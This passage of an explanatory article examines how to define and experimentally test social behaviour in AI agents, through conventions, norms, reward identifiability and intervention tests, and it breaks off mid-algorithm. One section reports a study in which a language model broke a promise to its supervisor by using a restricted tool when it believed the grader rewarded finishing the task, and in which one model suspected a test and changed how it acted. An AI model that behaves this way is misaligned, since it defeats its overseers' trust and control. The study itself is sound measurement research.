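# Indicators of social behaviour in AI agents

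## What does it mean to call an AI agent's behaviour social?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. When several agents work in the same place, such as trading programs in a market or robots in a warehouse, each agent's actions affect what the others can achieve. The agents often develop regular patterns, such as taking turns, keeping out of each other's way or settling on one way of signalling. Some researchers call these patterns social behaviour. Calling a pattern social implies something about its cause, which is hard to see from outside.

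Two delivery robots might each move right whenever they meet another machine in a narrow corridor. The first does so from habit, because boxes usually cluttered the left side during its training, and it would move right for a pillar too. The second moves right because it expects the oncoming robot to keep right as well. Someone who watched both for a week might find no difference. But if the oncoming robots kept to their left, the first robot would drive into them, while the second would start moving left after meeting a few.

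The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the same point about people in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). She says she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. A record of her behaviour alone would not show that only the second choice depends on what she expects others to do.

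An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action given what it has observed. Engineers may write this rule, or the agent may learn it. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns it by trial and error from a *reward*, a numerical score that its designers attach to outcomes. A *private reward*, such as a trading program's own profit, depends on how well one agent does, and only that agent tries to raise it. A *global reward*, such as the number of parcels a team of robots delivers in an hour, is a single score for the whole team, and every member tries to raise it. A *multi-agent system* is a computer system in which several agents interact.

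In a *language-model agent*, a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) chooses the actions. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, list the usual parts: a profile that gives the model a role, a memory of earlier events, a way of breaking a task into steps, and tools such as web search. Programmers wrote out the beliefs and plans of older agents, so an engineer could look up what one agent believed about another. In a language-model agent, some of that knowledge is in readable text, in the prompt and the memory, and the rest is in billions of network weights that are hard to interpret. Bădică and colleagues also report that experienced researchers in the field suspect many so-called multi-agent systems built this way lack real autonomy and rich social interaction.

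### The Fraunhofer definition

In December 2025 three researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin institute for communication systems, proposed a definition that ties the word "social" to causes. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, assume that an agent behaves socially when its policy "depends on models of others and on shared rules", and not only on a private or global reward. A *model of others* is whatever in the agent predicts another agent's actions, beliefs or intentions and feeds into its own choice. A *shared rule* is a convention or norm that several agents follow and expect each other to follow. The three researchers then give five typical indicators:

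- The agent sends messages that change what others believe, or what they have committed themselves to. A *commitment* is an undertaking by one agent to another that others can observe and hold it to.
- It revises its plans according to the intentions it infers in others.
- It takes part in sanctioning others or in updating their reputations.
- It converges with others on shared symbols or protocols.
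- It adapts to norms that have emerged in the group and that do not reduce to hard-coded rules.

The definition and its five indicators come from a single paragraph, beginning "We assume", in a study of more than seventy pages on another subject. The paragraph has no citations and gives no way of measuring any of the indicators. Darius and colleagues don't say how many of them an agent has to show, or whether an agent could show all five and still fail the definition. Earlier in the study they describe their basic definitions as working ones, neither universal nor exhaustive, and it seems fair to read this one the same way. The assumption does have merit as a working one, because it could turn out false of a given agent. An agent's behaviour is not social, however cooperative it looks, if nothing about the other agents or their rules affects what it does.

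They study systemic risk, meaning harm to a large part of society, that arises from the interaction of many agents. Norms matter to them because they can form among agents without anyone planning them. Their main example is a welfare state of the near future. A public authority's agent scores a citizen's application and marks the citizen as high-risk, perhaps because of a postcode that correlates with ethnicity or income. The agents of the tax office and the job centre receive the label without the data behind it. They have learned from similar records, so they tend to agree, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. Extra checks on the citizen then find extra irregularities. Eventually "high-risk" becomes a norm about how to treat certain people, and the country has a system of social scoring that nobody designed.

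Darius and colleagues rely on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, for the early steps. The authorities ran SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and its risk reports could pass to other agencies. Darius and colleagues present the rest as a forecast and say they know of no welfare authority that uses a multi-agent system of this kind.

Much of this cascade could happen without any agent meeting the paper's own definition. An agent that reads "high-risk" in a file, and treats it like an age or an address, needs no model of the agent that wrote it. Agents with the same training data will agree without sharing a rule. The definition applies only at the last step, where agents treat people in a certain way because other agents do so and expect it, and SyRI offers the least evidence for that step.

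### Two conditions in one sentence

The definition requires both models of others and shared rules, and an agent can have one without the other. For example, a pricing program that predicts a competitor's next price in order to undercut it has a model of another agent, but it follows no rule that the two share. A robot might instead be programmed to keep right in a building where all the other robots keep right and expect each other to do so. This robot follows a shared rule, but it makes no predictions about other agents.

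Read literally, the definition counts neither the robot nor the pricing program as social. Most people would accept that for the robot, but the pricing program is a harder case. So is an agent that deceives its partners, since deception requires a detailed model of the victim. Perhaps the deceptive agent does meet the definition, because lying requires a common language and the meanings of words are conventions. The five indicators do not settle the matter, because they are unevenly divided between the definition's two conditions. Messages and revised plans are mostly evidence of a model of others, while common symbols and adaptation to norms are mostly evidence of a shared rule.

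A policy can also depend on a rule that the agent never visibly follows. *The Rules We Live By* gives an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. The Ik had a norm that one must return favours. They repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour would offer help and put them in debt, and they hunted alone and furtively to avoid sharing the catch. Nobody broke the norm or was seen following it, but the night repairs make no sense without it. Counting how often AI agents comply with a rule could entirely miss this kind of dependence.

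The definition also does not exclude reward, since its wording is "rather than solely". A policy learned from reward may well contain a model of the agent's partners, because predicting a partner is often a good way to earn reward. The definition does not resolve the objection that reward might then explain everything that looks social.

In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose a rival definition for language-model agents. They too hold that fluent language does not make an agent social. In their view, an agent is social when it enacts a role, which a persona description defines through traits, values, goals, constraints, relationships and commitments. Their case is conceptual, like the Fraunhofer one, and they concede that a persona is not sufficient for social agency without norms, memory and relationships. But a persona description is only evidence of what the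 designers wanted. An agent with the persona of a considerate nurse might still act the same way whatever its colleagues do. The Fraunhofer wording is easier to test, because an experimenter can change what the colleagues do and see whether the agent's choices change.

### Beliefs about others and goals for others

The idea that social action starts in the individual agent's view of other agents long predates language models. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, begins with agents that share a world and face interference (one agent's actions hinder another's goals) and dependence (one agent needs another to reach its goal). Both make coordination necessary. Castelfranchi then distinguishes weak social action, which is based on beliefs about other agents' minds, from strong social action, which is based on goals about their minds and actions. A robot shows weak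 social action when it predicts where another robot is heading and steps aside, and strong social action when it flashes a light to get the other to wait.

Strong social action has two basic ingredients, goal delegation and goal adoption. In *goal delegation*, an agent has a goal and gets another agent to pursue it. In *goal adoption*, an agent decides to pursue a goal because another agent has it. Suppose a small robot delegates by leaving a heavy crate in the aisle, counting on a larger robot to carry it. The larger robot adopts the goal if it carries the crate because the smaller one needs it moved. If it carries the crate because every delivered crate raises its own score, it has not adopted the goal, even though the crate still arrives. Castelfranchi builds commitment, exchange and cooperation out of delegation and adoption, so it matters a good deal why the larger robot carries the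 crate.

Castelfranchi also objects to confusing social action with collective action or with communication. Both objections apply to today's systems. A team that learns from a global reward acts collectively, but quite possibly no member has any belief about another. Agents can also exchange messages without any effect. Darius and colleagues summarise the weak and strong kinds of social action before they give their definition, but their phrase "models of others" requires only the weak kind. Messages meant to change a partner's commitments, and sanctions meant to change its conduct, belong to the strong kind.

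Neither Castelfranchi nor Bicchieri requires beliefs and expectations to be conscious, even in people, which makes it less of a stretch to attribute them to a robot. Castelfranchi (2014), in *Minds as social institutions*, allows that the beliefs and goals people ascribe to one another may be only implicit, while everyone routinely acts "as if" they were there. *The Rules We Live By* treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions and offers a way to identify them. A researcher can ask a person who tells the truth without thinking about it whether he would continue if he came to realise that people lie systematically. If he would stop, his honesty depended on expecting honesty from others, though he may never have consciously thought so. The same question makes sense for an AI agent, and an experimenter can often create the changed conditions and observe what the agent does.

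### Conventions, sanctions and norms

"Shared rules" covers at least two things, conventions and social norms, and theorists disagree about norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions based on what an agent has in memory, which makes them particularly well suited to language-model agents.

For them a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people or agents reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Saying "hello" into a ringing phone is one. Something has to be said, any other word would do, and people use this one because others do. A woodworking technique that spreads because it makes stronger joints is a skill and does not count. To make this exact, let *m* be the agent's memory, *o* what it observes (the phone rings) and *a* its usual action ("hello"). Now replace every record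 of *a* following *o*, whoever performed it, with some different action *a′*. Leibo and colleagues suggest "duck duck duck". Call the edited memory *m′*. Somewhat simplified, the agent is sensitive to convention if

p(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < p(*a* | *o*, *m*)  and  p(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < p(*a′* | *o*, *m′*).

After the edit, the agent says "hello" less often than before and less often than "duck duck duck". A fuller version also requires the new greeting to become more likely as the share of edited memories grows. An experimenter could make this edit directly if the agent is a language model whose memory is a text file. If the agent is a robot that learned by reinforcement, the precedents are hard to isolate in its weights, so the experimenter would probably have to retrain it among different partners.

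A *sanction* is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. It can be as slight as a reminder, but it can also harm whoever gives it, for instance by souring a relationship. It need not reach the offender. Gossip works as a sanction because the people who hear it learn what others disapprove of. The formal definition again uses an edit to memory. If a record of disapproval is added after some agent's action, an agent that is sensitive to sanctions becomes less likely to take that action itself. Leibo and colleagues do not include a numerical reward in this definition, though they grant that one could redescribe it in terms of reward.

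They then define a *norm* using the other two concepts. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and that pattern extends across a whole society, including strangers. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Matching the thread of a nut to the thread of a bolt is a convention that persists without sanctions. Other people encourage skilful woodworking, but it is not a convention, because the woodworker also has physical reasons for working that way.

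*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) defines a *social norm* through what people expect. If only one person were left alive, physical objects would still exist but norms would not, because the beliefs that sustained them would be gone. A social norm requires people to recognise that a rule exists and applies to their situation, and to prefer to follow it on condition that two expectations hold. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule, and the normative expectation is that they think one ought to follow it. This condition makes "nobody else pays" a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues. "All the others did it" does not excuse a murder, because moral norms bind regardless of what others do. A convention needs only the empirical expectation, because everyone mainly wants to match everyone else, whereas social norms apply where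 self-interest favours breaking the rule.

The two accounts agree on many everyday cases but disagree on some that matter for AI agents. They differ most plainly on enforcement. For Leibo and colleagues, a norm exists only where there is a pattern of sanctioning, whereas *The Rules We Live By* allows for social norms that nobody enforces. (Darius and colleagues include possible sanctions in the normative expectation when they summarise Bicchieri, which makes her view seem closer to that of Leibo and colleagues than it does in her own chapter.) Because a sanction can be very mild, the two accounts differ less on enforcement than they seem to, but they still differ.

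Group size can also affect whether a shared rule counts as a norm. Bicchieri describes a motorcycle gang whose members wear red bandannas and take offence at anyone who turns up without one. She calls this a group norm. Leibo and colleagues would call it a tradition among people who know one another, because they reserve the word "norm" for rules that bind strangers. Half a dozen AI agents that have met hundreds of times in the same experiment are more like the gang than a society of strangers.

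The accounts differ most on what must be happening inside the agent. Suppose ten language-model agents share a fixed budget of computing time, and each uses less than a tenth of it. To apply the account of Leibo and colleagues, one would search the agents' messages for disapproval of heavy users, check that this disapproval spreads by precedent, and see whether an agent that reads about it cuts its own use. The agents' beliefs about each other's opinions would be irrelevant. Bicchieri's account makes those beliefs essential, so one would have to change what an agent expects the others to use and, separately, what it expects them to approve of. If the agent still used less than a tenth after both changes, it would be following a habit or an instruction in its prompt.

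## Can reward alone explain behaviour that looks social?

Under the Fraunhofer definition, behaviour is social only if something besides reward affects the agent's choices. A critic can object that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of reward, because for any policy, someone can write a reward function that the policy maximises. The critic can add that an agent whose only goal is its own reward still has to predict the agents around it, because their actions affect that reward. Its models of others would then be another product of reward, and the word "social" would not identify a distinct kind of behaviour.

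### Every policy maximises some reward

For any policy, we can define a reward that it maximises. For example, a robot might turn in a circle whenever it sees another robot. If the reward is 1 for doing whatever the robot's policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, the robot earns the highest possible reward by turning. We could define a reward in the same way for a robot that never turns, so this method doesn't explain why either robot behaves as it does.

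Inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has long faced this problem, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to several causes. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, since no action does better than any other. Changing the units of a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change what the agent does. And two rewards may produce the same behaviour in the one environment where the agent has been observed, even if they would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

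Experiments can remove only the last of these causes. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* gives a reward, or perhaps square *y* gives a smaller one and the agent passes through *y* when it lies on a shortest path. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls, but not by watching the same maze for longer. If the agent heads for *y* when *x* is eleven steps away and *y* is only four, then *y* gives a reward. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment can recover a reward function to any desired precision, apart from its units, in a small number of experiments. In their simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method based on observing a single maze still got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. No number of experiments, however, can rule out the constant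 reward.

Even complete knowledge of the policy in a single environment is not enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for a standard class of problems, an observer who knows the optimal policy perfectly still cannot separate what the agent gains now from what it expects to gain later. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Any of the candidate rewards will therefore predict that the robot will turn in circles tomorrow in the same hall. But they lead to different predictions of what it would do if the other robots behaved differently, which is what the Fraunhofer definition is about.

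The critic's first claim is true, but because it fits every possible behaviour, it cannot count against a claim about what a particular agent depends on.

### Must a reward maximiser predict the others?

A theorem supports part of the second claim. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals made of a sequence of steps. They prove that if such an agent does reasonably well at all of them, its policy contains a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and training. The proof is a procedure for extracting that model. You give the agent a goal of the form "achieve A or achieve B", where A and B are incompatible, and observe which it pursues. The choice shows which is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together narrow down the probabilities.

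Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, *n* the largest number of steps in a goal, and *δ* the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

Another robot's habits can be part of the environment. Suppose that robot keeps left half the time (*P* = 0.5), and the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. The error bound is then about 0.08, so the agent's policy contains a fairly good estimate of how often the other robot keeps left. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and also proves the result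 for less general agents.

The original theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same over time, which partners that are learning would violate. More importantly, it covers only agents with a wide range of goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy gives no useful information about how likely any outcome is. A robot in a building where everyone keeps left can earn a perfect score by keeping left, without predicting anything.

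Only some reward maximisers therefore need to model other agents, and these would satisfy one of the two conditions in the Fraunhofer definition.

### "Reward is enough" and its rival

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make the most ambitious version of the objection in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in a reply by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley). In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that the hypothesis fails to explain abilities including social intelligence, language and imitation, and traces the idea to the *Homo economicus* of political economy. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) more narrowly dispute the assumption that a single number can represent the reward, which leaves open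 whether a richer kind of reward would be enough.

Leibo and colleagues, whose definitions of convention and sanction use edits to an agent's memory, explain human decisions without reward. In their theory, a person acts as if answering three questions, taken from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? Something like a language model in the brain completes the pattern, and the answer to the last question is the action. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely completion is that she eats the banana. She doesn't compare scores for the two options in either case. A language-model agent with a written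 memory can work in the same way.

This theory does not assign numerical values to sanctions. Which words or gestures count as disapproval is itself a matter of convention, so a researcher who models a group does not have to decide in advance how many points to subtract for a frown. Leibo and colleagues also do not think that approval from different groups has a common scale. For example, one person may belong to a community that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that prefers smoky Scotch. The community has no view on which Scotch is better, and its disapproval cannot be converted into an equivalent amount of the club's. People act on one group's standards in some settings and on the other's elsewhere.

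Leibo and colleagues also think reward theories struggle to explain where tastes come from. Someone with many happy memories of listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it next time. Here behaviour produces the preference, whereas a reward theory normally derives behaviour from preferences. Reward theorists can add a second, slower process that shapes the rewards, and some have. Leibo and colleagues compare such additions to the epicycles that astronomers once needed to keep the Earth at the centre of the planets' orbits.

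But they claim that their explanation is simpler, not that reward theories get any facts wrong. They think both approaches are general enough to cover all the facts. To a reader who suspects that "sanction" could be reduced to a reward term, they answer "Of course you can!" The translation also works in the other direction. A strong enough language model will act like a reward maximiser if it is given the sentence "the goal of this game is to maximise *r*", a description of the position and a request for the next move.

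The case for pattern completion as a simpler explanation than reward is stronger for people than for AI agents. Nobody can look up a person's reward function, so a theorist has to invent one. In a robot trained by reinforcement, the designers wrote the reward into the code, so a theorist doesn't need to assume that it exists. Language-model agents are in between, because they learn first from text and then, usually, from some form of reward as well. Pattern completion is also less simple than it seems. A network with billions of weights can complete almost any pattern, so "it did what seemed appropriate" is about as hard to refute as "it maximised some reward". Either explanation becomes testable only when its supporters say what would make the agent act differently.

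### What trained the agent and what it responds to

Reinforcement learning uses reward as a signal to change the weights of an agent's network, and the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is usually nothing more than that. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash builds routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away, but the trained robot need not value the reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several motives that the same training could produce, including the pursuit of reward for its own sake, a mixture of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, all of which can lead to behaviour that training reinforces. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that agents with different motives can behave identically in training but very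 differently once in use.

This suggests replying to the critic by reading the Fraunhofer definition as a claim about what the trained policy responds to when it acts. "Reward produced this policy" then doesn't compete with that claim, because it explains how the policy was learned. Even if a robot learned to predict its partners only because prediction was rewarded, its choices still depend on its predictions.

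This reading leads to an *intervention test*: change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the agent's choice changes. Let π(*a* | *b*, *r*, *z*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a*, where *b* is the partner's behaviour as far as the agent can tell, *r* is the group's rule, and *z* is everything else, including the table of payoffs. The experimenter picks two values of *b* and computes

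*D*(partner) = ½ Σₐ | π(*a* | *b*₁, *r*, *z*) − π(*a* | *b*₀, *r*, *z*) |.

The result is 0 if the agent acts the same way in both cases and 1 if its actions are entirely different. An agent that keeps left 90% of the time with one partner and 30% with another scores 0.6. *D*(rule) is calculated the same way, except that the rule changes and the partner's behaviour stays fixed.

Holding the payoffs fixed means keeping the number of points for each combination of actions the same. The score an agent can expect from keeping left still changes when its partner changes, and a reward maximiser with a model of its partner will respond to that. This response counts as dependence on the partner, because the agent reached it by predicting the partner. If the experimenter changed the points as well, nobody could tell which change the agent had responded to. The experimenter also has to change the partner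 deliberately, because in a log of past meetings, unusual partners may have appeared mostly in unusual corridors, and the corridor could then explain the agent's behaviour.

### Five robots in a corridor

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each must keep to its own left or its own right. If they pick the same side, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. The pair also has a team score, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a block. The posted rule is "keep left", and in the last 20 meetings everyone did. Consider five policies that one of these robots might have:

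- *Habit*: keep left, whatever happens.
- *Score-learner*: keep a running average of its own score for each side and pick the higher. This robot takes in no information about its partner. Left has averaged 1 so far, and right, which it has never tried, stands at 0.
- *Partner-modeller*: estimate the probability *q* that this partner will keep left, and pick the side with the higher expected score for itself.
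- *Team optimiser*: make the same estimate, and pick the side with the higher expected team score.
- *Rule-follower*: do what the group's current rule requires.

All five keep left, and a thousand more meetings of the same sort would not tell them apart.

The partner-modeller expects a score of *q* from keeping left and 1 − *q* from keeping right, so it switches to the right when *q* falls below one half. It could estimate *q* by a standard formula, the number of lefts plus one, divided by the number of meetings plus two. After 20 lefts in 20 meetings, *q* is 21/22, or about 0.95. If the experimenter swaps in a partner that kept right in all 20 meetings, *q* is 1/22, and the partner-modeller goes right. The team optimiser also goes right, but the other three keep left and get stuck.

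The change has to be large enough to alter a partner-modeller's prediction. If the old partner had started to keep right, a partner-modeller that weights every meeting equally would have needed 21 rights to outweigh the 20 lefts. Anyone who stopped the experiment after ten rights would have wrongly concluded that the agent was acting from habit.

The next test restores the old partner and adds an individual penalty for following the rule. The floor on the left might be rough, for example, so that this robot loses a point from its own score each time it keeps left, while the team score still counts only passes. With a penalty of *c* points, keeping left is worth *q* − *c*, so the partner-modeller now switches when *q* falls below (1 + *c*)/2. A one-point penalty raises the threshold to 1, where the partner-modeller would be indifferent even if it were certain that its partner would keep left.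 Its estimate is 21/22, just below the threshold, so it goes right. A half-point penalty would not have changed its choice, since the threshold would be only 0.75. The team optimiser keeps left because the penalty does not affect the team score.

If the point instead comes off the team's score whenever this robot keeps left, the team optimiser makes the same calculation and now goes right, while the partner-modeller now keeps left.

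None of these changes affects the rule-follower's behaviour, so it still looks the same as the robot with the habit. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the rule itself by posting a "keep right" notice. The robot under test must know that its partner has not received the notice and will keep left. Only the rule-follower will then go right. Without that knowledge, a partner-modeller would also go right, because it would expect its partner to obey the notice.

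The table gives each robot's choice at the first meeting after each change, before it has received any new score.

| Policy | Partner's record is all right | Left costs this robot a point | Left costs the team a point | Rule becomes "keep right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | left | left | left | left |
| Score-learner | left | left | left | left |
| Partner-modeller | **right** | **right** | left | left |
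| Team optimiser | **right** | left | **right** | left |
| Rule-follower | left | left | left | **right** |

The five policies make ten pairs. Changing the partner's record separates six of them, because the partner-modeller and the team optimiser each respond differently from the habit, the score-learner and the rule-follower. Either cost separates the partner-modeller from the team optimiser. Each cost also separates one of these two from the three robots that never react to costs, but changing the partner's record already does that. Changing the rule separates the rule-follower from the habit and the score-learner. The costs alter the payoffs, so they show whose score a robot is trying to raise, not whether its behaviour depends on other agents.

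The habit and the score-learner are still indistinguishable, and can be told apart only over time. Suppose both keep meeting the partner that goes right, and the score-learner occasionally tries the other side at random. If it moves each running average a tenth of the way towards the latest score, the average for right overtakes the average for left after seven tries of each, while the habit never changes.

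Agents that don't model their partners can still produce elaborate patterns of behaviour. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 agents in a simulated field of berries. Each agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and could replant unripe berries in a colour of its choice. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so every agent gained from a single-colour field, but the agents had different favourites. Each agent learned only from its own reward, by gradually updating stored values and without planning ahead. The population still established conventions and switched between them, and some agents worked towards a colour they liked less.

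Köster and colleagues compare this kind of learning to two people in a rowing boat who find a common stroke by trial and error, and have to find a new one the same way when the wind changes. The score-learner in the corridor also behaves this way, so the timing of a change in behaviour is evidence of what information an agent uses. An agent that adapts at the first meeting is using information about its partner, whereas one that adapts after a few dozen meetings may only be using its own scores. The berry-planters are a less clear-cut case, because they could see the colours that others had planted and may have learned to react to them.

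### The same test on a language model

Experimenters can run this kind of test on real systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a language model does what its developers intend or what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, like the five robots before anyone changed anything.

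Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed to finish a task. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. With a model from late in that run, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. With a model from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

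The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. Most of the late model's tendency to keep commitments depended on what it predicted would earn reward, but someone who saw it only in the second condition, where it kept them in nine cases out of ten, might have concluded that it respected commitments. Reward alone can therefore sometimes explain behaviour that looks social, and when it does, an experiment can show it. The late model does depend on a model of something outside itself, the grader, but this helps it meet the Fraunhofer definition only if an automated scorer counts as another agent.

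The experiment also shows how hard it is to hold everything else fixed. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not change the belief about the grader alone. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then uses that style more, it may be pleasing the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like the style, or the documents may simply have brought the style to mind. They therefore always set the grader against another party with the opposite preference, and compared the two copies:

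gap = rate(grader wants *f*, other party wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, other party wants *f*),

where "rate" is how often the model does *f*. Merely mentioning *f* should affect both rates about equally and so cancel out. As a check, they trained models to flatter one particular authority and found, on short programming tasks, that the largest gap always favoured that authority.

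They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may take such a statement as a sign that it is being tested. When they did state it, one recent model suspected a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted. As a side effect, both versions of the documents lowered the earlier model's rate of broken promises to well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. An experimenter who tells a language-model agent that its partner has started to cheat will face the same difficulties.

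### A taste for following rules

None of the five robots meets both conditions of the Fraunhofer definition. A sixth robot does better by predicting its partner as the partner-modeller does and also treating following the group's rule as worth *w* points. When the rule is "keep left", keeping left is worth *q* + *w* to it and keeping right is worth 1 − *q*, so it goes right only if *q* is below (1 − *w*)/2. When the rule is "keep right", it goes left only if *q* is above (1 + *w*)/2. With *w* = 0.4, these thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7. The robot therefore follows the rule when its partner is hard to predict, but goes along with a partner that is almost sure to break the rule, to avoid a block.

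A defender of "reward is enough" will say that the sixth robot maximises private reward like any other, and that its reward function includes 0.4 points for obedience. No experiment in the corridor can refute this, because the two descriptions predict the same choice for every partner and every notice on the wall, whatever the robot has to give up. Leibo and colleagues could say instead that the robot does what a robot like itself does in a corridor like this, and that third description would fit equally well.

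However, the experiment does measure *w*, which is the distance between the two thresholds. That distance is zero for a robot that ignores the rule. Anyone who calls the 0.4 points a reward has to include the group's current rule in the reward function, and so concedes that the robot's choices depend on the rule. The remaining disagreement is about whether "reward" is the right name for those points. Darius and colleagues don't say whether a policy with such a reward function would depend "solely" on private reward.

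The thresholds also do not show why *w* stays above zero. The robot might expect a penalty for breaking the rule, or believe that a grader is watching. It might obey any notice on the wall, including one that every other robot ignores, in which case the rule is hardly a shared one. An experimenter can test each possibility by removing the penalty, the grader or the other robots' compliance. A robot can also pass the first test with a simple learned reaction, "if the record shows mostly rights, go right", and no idea of what its partner is trying to do. Pairing it with partners whose records resemble nothing in its training would help to check for this, because such a reaction is more likely to fail there than a real prediction.

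## Does a message change what another agent does?

The first Fraunhofer indicator is a message that changes what another agent believes or has committed itself to. Observing that agents send messages, or that a team does better when they can, is easy but doesn't show that any agent took in what another sent. The intervention test from the corridor also works here, with the experimenter changing only the message.

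### What a higher team score leaves open

Researchers who train agents to communicate usually compare a team that has a message channel with one without. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this practice and proposed the tests that later work builds on. The paper accepts that if a channel raises the reward, the agents must be using it somehow, but it calls the comparison coarse, and there are several ways to misread it.

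Suppose two robots deliver parcels through the same narrow door, and one of them broadcasts a random 0 or 1 every minute. The robots could learn that the first goes through on a 1 and the second on a 0. The team would deliver more parcels, even though the broadcasts contain no information about where either robot is or what it plans to do. A coin flip that both robots could see would work equally well.

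The lack of a gain is also hard to interpret, because a team without a channel may reach the same score through a learned convention. Switching off the channel in a trained team doesn't help much either. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, so replacing messages with a row of zeros can lower the score even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training separate teams from scratch, with and without the channel.

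### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if at least one message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with a blank message. In symbols, there is a message *m* for which

‖ π(*o*, **0**) − π(*o*, *m*) ‖ > 0,

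where *o* is what the listener observes, **0** is the blank message, and the bars measure the distance between the courses of action that the policy would follow.

Signalling and listening can occur separately. A robot that flashes a light when its battery is low is signalling, even if no other robot has a camera, and one that brakes at every flash is listening, even if the flashes come from a faulty lamp. Lowe and colleagues admit that their definitions are very loose and that most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much an agent signals or listens than whether it does.

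Three of the measures they discuss use the same formula. It is the *mutual information* between a message *m* and an action *a*, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I* = Σₐ Σₘ p(*a*, *m*) log [ p(*a*, *m*) / ( p(*a*) p(*m*) ) ].

If the message and the action are unrelated, p(*a*, *m*) equals p(*a*) p(*m*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The measures differ in which agent takes the action *a* and in how the experimenter obtains the probabilities.

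- *Speaker consistency* takes the message and the next action of the same agent, and counts how often each pair occurs over many games. It measures signalling.
- *Instantaneous coordination* takes one agent's message and the other agent's action, and counts pairs in the same way. It was the only measure in the literature they reviewed that was designed to detect listening.
- *Causal influence of communication* also takes one agent's message and the other's action, but the experimenter feeds messages to the listener deliberately and does the calculation separately for each game.

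The algorithm for causal influence goes as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give both agents their observations, *o*₁ for the listener and *o*₂ for the speaker.
2. For each possible message *m*, read off the probability p(*m*) = π₂(*m* | *o*₂) that the speaker would send it in this game.
3. Give the listener that message, with everything else unchanged, and read off the probability p(*a* | *m*) = π₁(*a* | *o*₁, *m*) of each action.
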